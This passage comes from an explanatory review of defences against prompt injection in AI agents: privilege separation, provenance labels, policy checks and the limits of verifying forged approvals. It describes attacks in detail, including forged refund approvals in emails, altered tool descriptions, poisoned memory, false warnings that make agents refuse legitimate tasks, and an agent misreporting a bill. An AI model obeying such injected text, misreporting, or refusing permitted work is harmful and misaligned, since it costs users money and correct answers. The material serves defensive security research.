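Litvak comes closest to answering this question for a single decision, because the 73 emails resemble what an informed attacker would send. The AttriGuard experiment comes closest for agents that act over many steps, but it used only 14 tasks and one fixed conflicting instruction. An attacker who could revise the instruction might do much better, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker did with forged approvals. Rerunning the AttriGuard tasks with such an attacker against both versions, and recording the delay, would provide most of the missing evidence.

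## Privilege separation and what it guarantees

A screening model can fail because it has to judge text that an attacker may have written. Privilege separation relies less on that judgment because the component that reads untrusted content can't authorise consequential actions, so an attacker gains less by deceiving it. This provides firmer guarantees than a detector or a screening model does, but they cover which actions an agent takes and who can permit them, not whether what it read is true.

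### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The design draws on two older ideas in computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the authority it needs for its current task. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, that held more authority than a user's task required. It could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory contained billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, and this idea is behind David C's description of language models as "inherently confusable".

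*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) applies both ideas to agents. An assistant that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending or deleting email. If it has them while it reads a stranger's message, the user's safety depends on the model refusing to misuse them.

The finance office's assistant has to read strangers' emails and also pay refunds, so removing tools doesn't solve the office's problem. Privilege separation divides such a program into parts with different powers. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) gives the example of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Its developers split it into a process with few privileges and a small privileged monitor, which communicate through a narrow channel. An attacker who takes over the first process doesn't gain the monitor's powers.

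### How CaMeL would handle the refund

CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, is the best-known version of this design for agents. It uses two language models. A planner sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and a reader sees untrusted content but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this division to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and tests it with newer models.

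Suppose the employee tells the assistant to pay the refund requested in this morning's email if the department head has approved it. CaMeL could handle the request like this:

1. The planner reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts the claimant's name and the amount, and looks for a matching approval in the company's records. If it finds one, it pays. Otherwise, it reports back to the employee.
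2. Ordinary software runs the program and gives the email to the reader, which returns the name and amount. Text in the email could make the reader return the wrong values, but the reader can't call the payment tool.
3. The software attaches a provenance tag to each value, and anything calculated from that value inherits the tag.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the call and its tags against a policy. If the policy allows payments only to accounts from the staff directory, an account number taken from the email stops the payment.

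The email's claim that the department head has approved the refund achieves nothing here, because the program looks for the approval elsewhere.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the central property control-flow integrity. Let u be the user's request, t the trusted descriptions of the tools and P(u, t) the program the planner writes from them. Then, whatever the untrusted data contains,

the agent's actions follow a path that already exists in P(u, t)

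Untrusted data can influence which path the program takes and which values the program passes to the tools, but the data can't add a path. If an email contains an instruction to send the payroll to a stranger, the program won't follow it, because it has no path that does so.

An attacker can still do a lot of harm by influencing which path the program takes. Suppose the planner had written a program that sends a payment if the email reports an approval. The false sentence would then make the program send the payment. The guarantee would still hold, because the planner wrote that path, but the attacker would get the money. A policy could prevent this, but only if someone had written a suitable one.

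A user can also unintentionally hand over the agent's authority. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks switched off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, and two attacks succeeded. In another category of tests, 138 of 141 injections succeeded with one model. Switching the checks on blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

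### Requests between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies, on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it fell from 24.6% to 0.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL.

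The remaining attacks all exploited the same gap in CaMeL, which protected each agent separately but let text lose its untrusted status between them. One agent included untrusted text in its request to a second agent, whose planner treated the whole request as its user's instruction. Coding agents make a similar mistake when they put a summary of earlier turns where the user's message belongs.

The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The software rejects any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool output, and provenance tags stay attached to the data. No attack succeeded against this version.

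### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design. Its planner chooses each step after the previous one, as an ordinary agent does, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. Software tracks two labels on every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

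When the agent combines data, the label on the result keeps the restrictions of every source. A mix of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

The software then enforces two rules. A consequential call can run only if the decision to make it and the values in it depend on trusted data alone. Information can go only to people who are allowed to read all of its sources. Designers can relax the first rule for particular values, for example by requiring a message's recipient to come from trusted data but allowing its text to come from a web page.

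If the planner read the refund email directly, everything it decided afterwards would count as untrusted, and the software would block the payment. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. When the planner needs information from the email, an isolated model without tools reads the email and stores the answer in another variable.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. The completion rates below are simple averages over the benchmark's four simulated workplaces.

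| Agent | Successful injections | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50.0% |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks, even for the basic agent. Hiding untrusted data mainly let the agent finish more tasks under those checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES had a task completion rate about 16 percentage points higher than the basic agent's under the same policies.

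The zeros depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES and 20 against the basic agent, both with policy checks. Costa and colleagues examined and discounted these. In some, the software had blocked the call, and in others the policy allowed the action. The rest changed the agent's text but not its actions. Excluding those is reasonable for a defence that controls actions, but many attacks on safety reasoning change only the agent's text.

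FIDES also has an exception for small answers. A planner sometimes needs to know something about an email, such as whether it requests a meeting, before choosing the next step. The isolated model can answer yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected command. But the answer can still be based on a forged approval. If the planner asks whether the department head has approved the refund, and the isolated model relies on the thief's email, a "yes" is enough for the thief to get the refund. The version they tested on AgentDojo didn't use this feature, so their results don't show how often such an answer would be wrong.

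### The cost in unfinished work

Later tests confirmed that injected commands rarely get past CaMeL on AgentDojo, but also found that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded and that the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports no successful attacks and a completion rate of 30.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about 35% in CaMeL's original paper. It attributes the difference to the agent's smaller budget in its tests.

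*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) compared CaMeL with an undefended agent running on GPT-4.1. CaMeL lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo from 86.0% to 42.5%. On AgentDyn, whose open-ended tasks require agents to adapt their plans as they learn more, it lowered the rate from 68.3% to zero. CaMeL is badly suited to these tasks because its planner must write its program before reading anything.

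An unfinished task can also make a defence look better than it is, because an agent that stops early can't complete the attacker's task either. *MetaPermit* (2026) found this in its own runs of CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Both the attack and the user's task failed in 5,581 cases, and in 4,706 of those the agent had made at most two tool calls. It usually retrieved some information and then stopped.

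CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. On 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They had to add the exact format of each tool's results to its description, because the planner writes the code that handles those results before it sees any.

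### Permission to use a tool

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software kit that connects a model to tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the source code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can use, a control that Mellafe Zuvic calls a capability gate. By default, none checks whether a particular call is authorised, given the amounts, accounts and other values in it.

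Mellafe Zuvic then tested what happens when a deceived model proposes an unauthorised payout, using a fixed output in place of the model and a simulated payment system. LangChain's standard code changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. A companion test gave the same result in LlamaIndex. Mellafe Zuvic read the code of Stripe's toolkit but did not test it. The tests show that LangChain and LlamaIndex lack a default check against such unauthorised calls, though developers can add their own. They do not measure how often real attacks succeed.

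A capability gate can't determine whether a call is authorised, because the same tool can be used honestly or dishonestly. For example, a merchant sometimes needs to change a payout account. The framework may check that the new account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number will also pass that check.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that checks each call against the operator's rules on tools, permitted values and any spending limit. It also requires a key that guards against accidental repeats, and it blocks the call if any check fails. The model can propose an account number but can't add one to the approved list. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls prompted by an adaptive attacker, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

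These small tests don't establish that the rules are right. An earlier version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a value computers use for undefined results, because the spending-limit check didn't catch it. Even the corrected version would pay an unauthorised refund if it was below the limit, it went to an approved account, and the operator hadn't written a rule requiring authorisation.

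### Where ToolFence lets a model grant permission

Operators can't write exact rules for every request in advance. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) has a model write the rules for each task. The model gets the user's request and reviewed descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted content. For each permitted call, it specifies where every sensitive value must come from. The recipient of a payment, for example, might have to match the name in the request or come from a particular field of a bill the user mentioned. Ordinary code then checks each proposed call against the rules, as well as how many times the agent has already used the permission.

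When the agent proposes a legitimate step that the first model didn't foresee, a model also decides whether to allow it. This isolated reviewer reads the proposal and can grant the missing permission. The code then enforces the new rule as strictly as the old ones, even if an attacker misled the reviewer into granting it.

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with CaMeL on four benchmarks. The table gives attack success rates with the model Qwen3-max.

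| Attack | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands (AgentDojo) | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered tool descriptions (MCPTox) | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Injected text and poisoned memory (ASB) | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Attacks spread over many steps (AgentLAB) | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

ToolFence lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 22 to 26 points for CaMeL. On 200 AgentDojo tasks, it took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

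CaMeL's planner reads tool descriptions and treats them as trusted, so an attacker who can write one can influence the plan. This plausibly explains CaMeL's result on altered tool descriptions. Control-flow integrity protects against text only if the designer has classified that text as untrusted.

Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence with individual parts removed, using Llama 3.3 70B on the ASB attacks. Removing the checks on values raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewer hardly changed attack success, at 4.8%, but reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

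The reviewer has more trouble with the attacks spread over many steps. Li and colleagues found that attackers could distribute false material across several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the job. They warn that the reviewer may then grant overly broad permissions. They didn't repeat the test without the reviewer on these attacks, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 29.4% comes from the reviewer's mistakes and how much from false data that satisfied valid rules.

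### Where RATION estimates risk

Du and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, built RATION to limit both an agent's individual actions and the total risk it takes during a task. Restarting a service once may fix it, but restarting it repeatedly can keep it offline, even if each restart is permitted.

Before the task begins, a model extracts any explicit limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment, and assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. For each category, RATION lists the permitted tools and limits the number of calls, the number of calls that change something or contact someone, and the amount of text processed. It sets these limits from past runs without attacks, normally at the level that 95% of those runs stayed within.

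RATION's code blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. When a call would exceed a limit based on past runs, the code only pauses the agent and prompts it to reconsider, and the agent can propose the call again. After each pause, the limit rises to 1.5 times its previous value, so after three pauses it is about 3.4 times the original. For these limits, RATION relies on the agent to check itself while the attacker's text is still in its context, so the same false belief can corrupt its reasoning again.

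On DTap, a benchmark covering 14 fields of work, RATION lowered the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% with GPT-5.4. The agent completed 80.4% of ordinary tasks with RATION and 80.7% without it. On three other benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Task completion fell by up to five percentage points on two of them and rose slightly on the third.

The explicit limits accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. In DTap's telecoms tasks, they reduced it from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of permitted tools reduced it further to 6.4%. The limits from past runs brought no further reduction there, but on AgentDyn they reduced it from 5.9% to 1.4%.

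Du and colleagues also tried adaptive attackers on the telecoms tasks, and the best one succeeded in 15.7% of cases. Two of the attack methods learned from feedback, and all of their successes relied on altered tool descriptions, which RATION trusts. When the software restored the original descriptions before each task, the success rate fell to 1.2%, even after the attackers had adapted to this change.

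### False warnings

If the tourist's agent runs on CaMeL, the planner writes a program that collects reviews, uses the reader to choose the best diving centre and returns the name. The false report about a lapsed certificate leads the reader to choose the rival centre. Every step follows the plan, so privilege separation does not protect the recommendation.

Privilege separation limits what the attacker can achieve next. The review can't make the agent send the tourist's passport details to a stranger unless the plan already includes such a step. The tags also show that the centre's name came from reviews and not from the tourist, so software could enforce the rule that the agent must ask before paying a company the user never mentioned. Blocking every payment that depends on a review would be safer still, but the agent then couldn't book anything it found by reading reviews.

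The same problem affects agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents, adding 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. A fabricated cookie notice could still mislead the agent, and a further check using two models couldn't reliably tell false notices from genuine ones without blocking legitimate work. As with a false safety warning, false content on the page leads the agent to take a step that its plan allows.

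### Forged approvals

Privilege separation helps most against forged approvals, because software can require an approval from a source that strangers can't write to. Iyer and Suresh Babu tested such a requirement with their system, which hides a dangerous tool from the agent until a record shows that someone has authorised its use. The test agent was a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction it could.

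| Who could write the authorisation record | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Trusted sources only | 0% |
| The attacker as well | 25% |

The 25% is the same as for a system that never checked authorisation, so all of the protection came from keeping the attacker away from the record. The figure does not measure how common such failures are, because the researchers wrote the tasks and gave exactly a quarter of them this weakness.

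Designers can lose the protection through a careless definition of approval. In the same benchmark, the tool that reads an email can also set the record that approves deleting it. Iyer and Suresh Babu specify that this approval must come from verified metadata or the user, never from the email's text. A developer who overlooked that condition would let the email approve its own deletion. For the same reason, the finance office's assistant must not be able to copy an email's claim into the approval system. (Requiring a separate record also means rejecting genuine approvals that arrive only by email.)

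### Falsified evidence

Provenance tags record where a value came from, not whether it is true. If ToolFence requires an account number to come from a particular bill, it blocks numbers from any other source. But if an attacker has changed the number on that bill, the false number passes because it comes from the required source. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could reject any value derived from untrusted data. That would stop this payment, but it would also stop every legitimate payment whose details appear only on a bill.

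Controlling an agent's actions also does not ensure that it reports its findings correctly. In one of Du and colleagues' adaptive tests, a user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The attacker had added a false billing rule to a tool's description. The agent looked up the correct customer and received the correct amount, $75.89, but told the user they owed $80.00. RATION did not intervene because it checks tool calls, not the content of answers.

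Sometimes the false value is in the user's own request. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence's rules on 285 unauthorised actions and found that the strictest version let five through, all from one task. The user had asked the agent to pay a "new landlord" and had given the attacker's account number. Because the user was the most trusted source in the system, the number passed every check on its origin. To catch the fraud, the agent would have needed evidence from outside the request, such as confirmation from the landlord on a phone number the user already had.

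## Whether any rule can separate true approvals from false ones

An approval that arrives in a stranger's email may be genuine or false. If a finance office's assistant ignores all such approvals, it will refuse money to some people who are entitled to it, and if it accepts them all, it will pay thieves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no policy can avoid both errors when the agent cannot check the claim. Their proof is short and sound, but its practical importance depends on what the office can check and how serious each error is.

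### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take their standard for a proper action from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that privacy in this theory means the appropriate flow of personal information, not secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its social context. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor follows the norms of healthcare, but the doctor would break them by passing the description to an advertiser.

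A complete norm specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass. Consent is a common transmission principle, and a judge's warrant is another. If a description omits one of the five, people may make different assumptions about it and disagree about whether the flow is proper.

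Nissenbaum's theory covers personal information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it to anything an agent does at someone's request, which gives these parameters for the refund email:

| Parameter | Question about the agent's action | Refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The claimant |
| Recipient | Who receives the result? | The holder of the account to be paid |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employer, who pays |
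| Information type | What does the request involve? | Paying a travel refund |
| Transmission principle | What authority permits it? | The department head's approval |

The assistant has only the claimant's word for the last row. The payment fits the office's norms if the approval is real and is wrong if it isn't, even though the other four rows are the same in both cases.

An agent can also identify all five parameters correctly and still misjudge whether an action is justified. Nissenbaum allows a new practice to override an established norm after weighing the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. An attacker can supply false information for that weighing. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming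 serves the user if this is true, but the sender may have made the story up.

### The argument

Imagine two mornings at the finance office. On the honest morning, the department head has approved the refund in conversation, and the claimant's email truthfully mentions it. On the fraudulent morning, the head has approved nothing, and a thief sends an identical email. The argument then runs as follows:

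1. After every available check, the assistant has the same information on both mornings.
2. Paying is right on the honest morning and wrong on the fraudulent one.
3. The assistant's decision can depend only on the information it has, including its memory, its tool outputs and the results of its checks.
4. The assistant therefore pays with the same probability, q, on both mornings.

It pays the thief with probability q and blocks the honest claimant with probability 1 − q, so

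P(pays the thief) + P(blocks the honest claimant) = q + (1 − q) = 1

At least one of these probabilities must be 50% or more. If the assistant always responds to the same information in the same way, it makes one of the two errors every time. A more capable model might choose a better q, but it can't reduce the sum.

This result applies to pairs of situations that look the same, not to the agent's overall error rate. An agent that rarely encounters such situations could still make very few mistakes.

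The argument also applies when honest and fraudulent requests look similar but not identical, as they often do. Let d be the total variation distance between what the agent observes in honest cases and what it observes in fraudulent ones. This distance is 0 if the observations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The share of honest requests the agent blocks and the share of fraudulent requests it lets through must add up to at least 1 − d. If d is 0.9, for example, an agent that blocks 2% of honest requests must let through at least 8% of fraudulent ones.

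*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a model that has to tell trusted text from untrusted text by its internal representations. It shows that some error is unavoidable if the representations of the two kinds of text overlap. Pant, Lohani and Kumar assume this overlap for the model's deeper layers. Their theorem doesn't cover systems in which software outside the model decides what is authorised.

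### Whether the two mornings must look the same

The weak point is the premise that the assistant has the same information on both mornings. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove such indistinguishable pairs of cases always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect these pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because an attacker can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them.

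This prediction is less certain than the theorem, because designers choose which facts an action depends on. If the office makes the payment tool require an entry in the approval system, it sets q to zero for claims without one, however the email is worded. The remaining drawback is that the tool also refuses honest claimants whose approval never reached the system.

To confirm an approval, the agent needs evidence beyond the email's text, such as a signature, an answer from the user or an independent record. Reading the email more carefully isn't enough because, as *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out, the text of a command doesn't show whether its source is authenticated.

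Many email systems already use signatures. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) specifies a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain take responsibility for a message. The recipient's software checks the signature against a public key that the domain publishes. A valid signature shows that the signed content hasn't changed since signing, but it doesn't prove who wrote the message or that what it says is true. If a dishonest employee sends the refund email through the company's own server, the signature will be valid even though the approval is false. Someone who stole the private key could also produce valid signatures.

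A signature from the department head on the approval itself would be much better evidence. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses similar signed records, called mandates, for purchases. A closed mandate authorises one specific transaction, while an open mandate states only the user's constraints, such as a budget, for the agent to follow later. An open mandate therefore solves only part of the original problem, because an agent can stay within budget and still buy from a fraudulent seller.

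Signed approvals also need widespread support to be useful. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, writes that current payment systems assume a person is present at checkout. These systems offer limited support for delegating authority to software or proving what a user intended.

Asking the user works only if the attacker can't answer the question. Kodathala and colleagues describe a security exercise in which two agents rightly distrusted an email, then tried to verify its owner by asking the same account, which might have been compromised. In another case, an agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive action, and both answers came from the unauthorised person who had requested it. Even a secure channel to the user may not be enough, because the user may not know the answer. The finance employee, for example,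 would have to ask what the department head decided. Each question also takes some of the user's attention.

An independent record avoids these interruptions, but it is only as reliable as the controls on who can edit it. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this with false warnings that told agents to hold back from legitimate work. Three models were told to check any warning against authoritative records or the underlying content, and each attempted 15 document tasks. When labels accurately showed where each piece of text came from, the models wrongly held back in 0% to 27% of tasks. When the attacker forged the labels but left the records alone, they did so in 0% to 20%. When the attacker also altered the records, the models held back in 93% to 100% of tasks. Holding back was the correct response to what the altered records contained, because they made the false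 warnings look the same as true ones.

Consulting several records helps if an attacker can't corrupt them all together. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-situations argument to payments, assuming that an attacker controls at most k independent sources. A checker that must never approve a wrong payment can then approve a payment only if exactly one fits the evidence. If two fit, each would be wrong in one of the possible situations, so the checker has to abstain.

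The checker needs more than 2k independent sources to recover the right value when k of them are corrupted, so it needs three if one is corrupted. With two sources, it can require agreement and stop safely when they differ, but an attacker who corrupts one can block the payment. With only one source, it needs something the attacker can't corrupt, such as the bank's record of who owns the account combined with a list of approved payees.

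Independent sources are scarce in practice. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 entries on sanctions lists, which name people and organisations subject to legal restrictions. About three quarters had a single issuing authority, and only about 15% had three or more. These figures probably overstate independence. In a sample of 450 software packages, none had three independent sources for its origin. Two records that looked separate both came from GitHub, so one compromise could falsify both.

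The norm can also be unclear even when the facts are verified. Suppose the head's deputy approved the refund while the head was on holiday. A perfect record would show who approved it, but not whether the office accepts a deputy's approval. The theorem takes the norm as given, so somebody at the office has to decide that.

### What a check is worth

The theorem adds the two error rates together, but the errors rarely cost the same. Suppose that acting rightly gains 10, acting wrongly loses 1,000 and refusing gains or loses nothing. If p is the chance that a claim is false, acting is worthwhile when

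10 × (1 − p) > 1,000 × p

This holds when p is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. If 5% of claims are false and the agent can't check them, it should refuse them all. Acting at random on some of them wouldn't help, since each payment loses money on average.

Now suppose the office adds a check that 95% of true claims and 1% of false ones pass. Of 10,000 claims, 9,500 are true and 500 are false. The check passes 9,025 of the true claims and five of the false ones, so the chance that a passed claim is false is

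5 / (9,025 + 5) ≈ 0.06%

That is well below the 1% threshold, so the agent can now act on the claims that pass.

| Policy | Average gain per claim |
|---|---|
| Pay every claim | −40.5 |
| Refuse every claim | 0 |
| Pay claims that pass the check | 8.5 |
| Pay exactly the true claims | 9.5 |

The check is worth buying if it costs less than 8.5 per claim. It rejects 970 claims, of which 475 are true, so a rejection is a reason to look further but doesn't prove fraud.

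These results depend heavily on the 1% pass rate for false claims. If attackers learned to get more than about 18% of false claims past the check, refusing everything would again be the better policy. That could happen quickly if the check relies on an email's wording, because an attacker can keep revising the email until it passes, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive attacker did.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that an error rate of a few percent may be tolerable for content quality but not for irreversible actions. If each false claim has an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The office should therefore limit repeated attempts in addition to measuring the pass rate.

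### Accepting some lost usefulness

Defenders of strict separation accept that their systems will refuse some legitimate requests. David C recommends a rule, taken from a discussion between Simon Willison and another developer, that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't pay refunds, whatever the email said. If the remaining risk is intolerable, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

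Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian correctly object that an agent cut off from outside content will also ignore genuine approvals. In the example, however, each missed approval costs 10 and each theft costs 1,000. If 5% of claims are false and the agent can't check them, refusing every claim costs an average of 40.5 less per claim than paying them all. When the potential harm is large or irreversible, the case for separation is stronger than the objection.

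Their case is weaker for routine work. If a wrong reply to an email loses only 50 and a right one still gains 10, the agent should act whenever the chance of a false claim is below about 17%. Refusing all such requests would give up most of the agent's value to prevent small losses. David C mentions one fix whose author admitted, according to the news site The Record, that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

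Refusal can also do serious harm. Suppose a message asks an agent to lock a stolen account, and ignoring a true request would lose 990. With the other figures unchanged, the agent should act if the claim is at least as likely to be true as false, so a strict rule that suits payments would be a bad one for locking accounts.

Attackers can also exploit a general preference for refusing. When Xiao told agents to prioritise caution, false warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash on 86.3% of tasks, up from 9.8%. Without a warning, the model completed 96% of tasks under either instruction. Software-enforced separation can avoid this problem only if it prevents strangers from using text to block actions as well as to approve them.

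When the office can wait, it also has an option besides paying or refusing. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves recommend that a system layer check claims against reliable evidence. If the refund has no entry in the approval system, the assistant can hold the payment and ask the department head to add one. An honest claimant then gets the money a day late, and a thief has to deceive the department head instead of the assistant.
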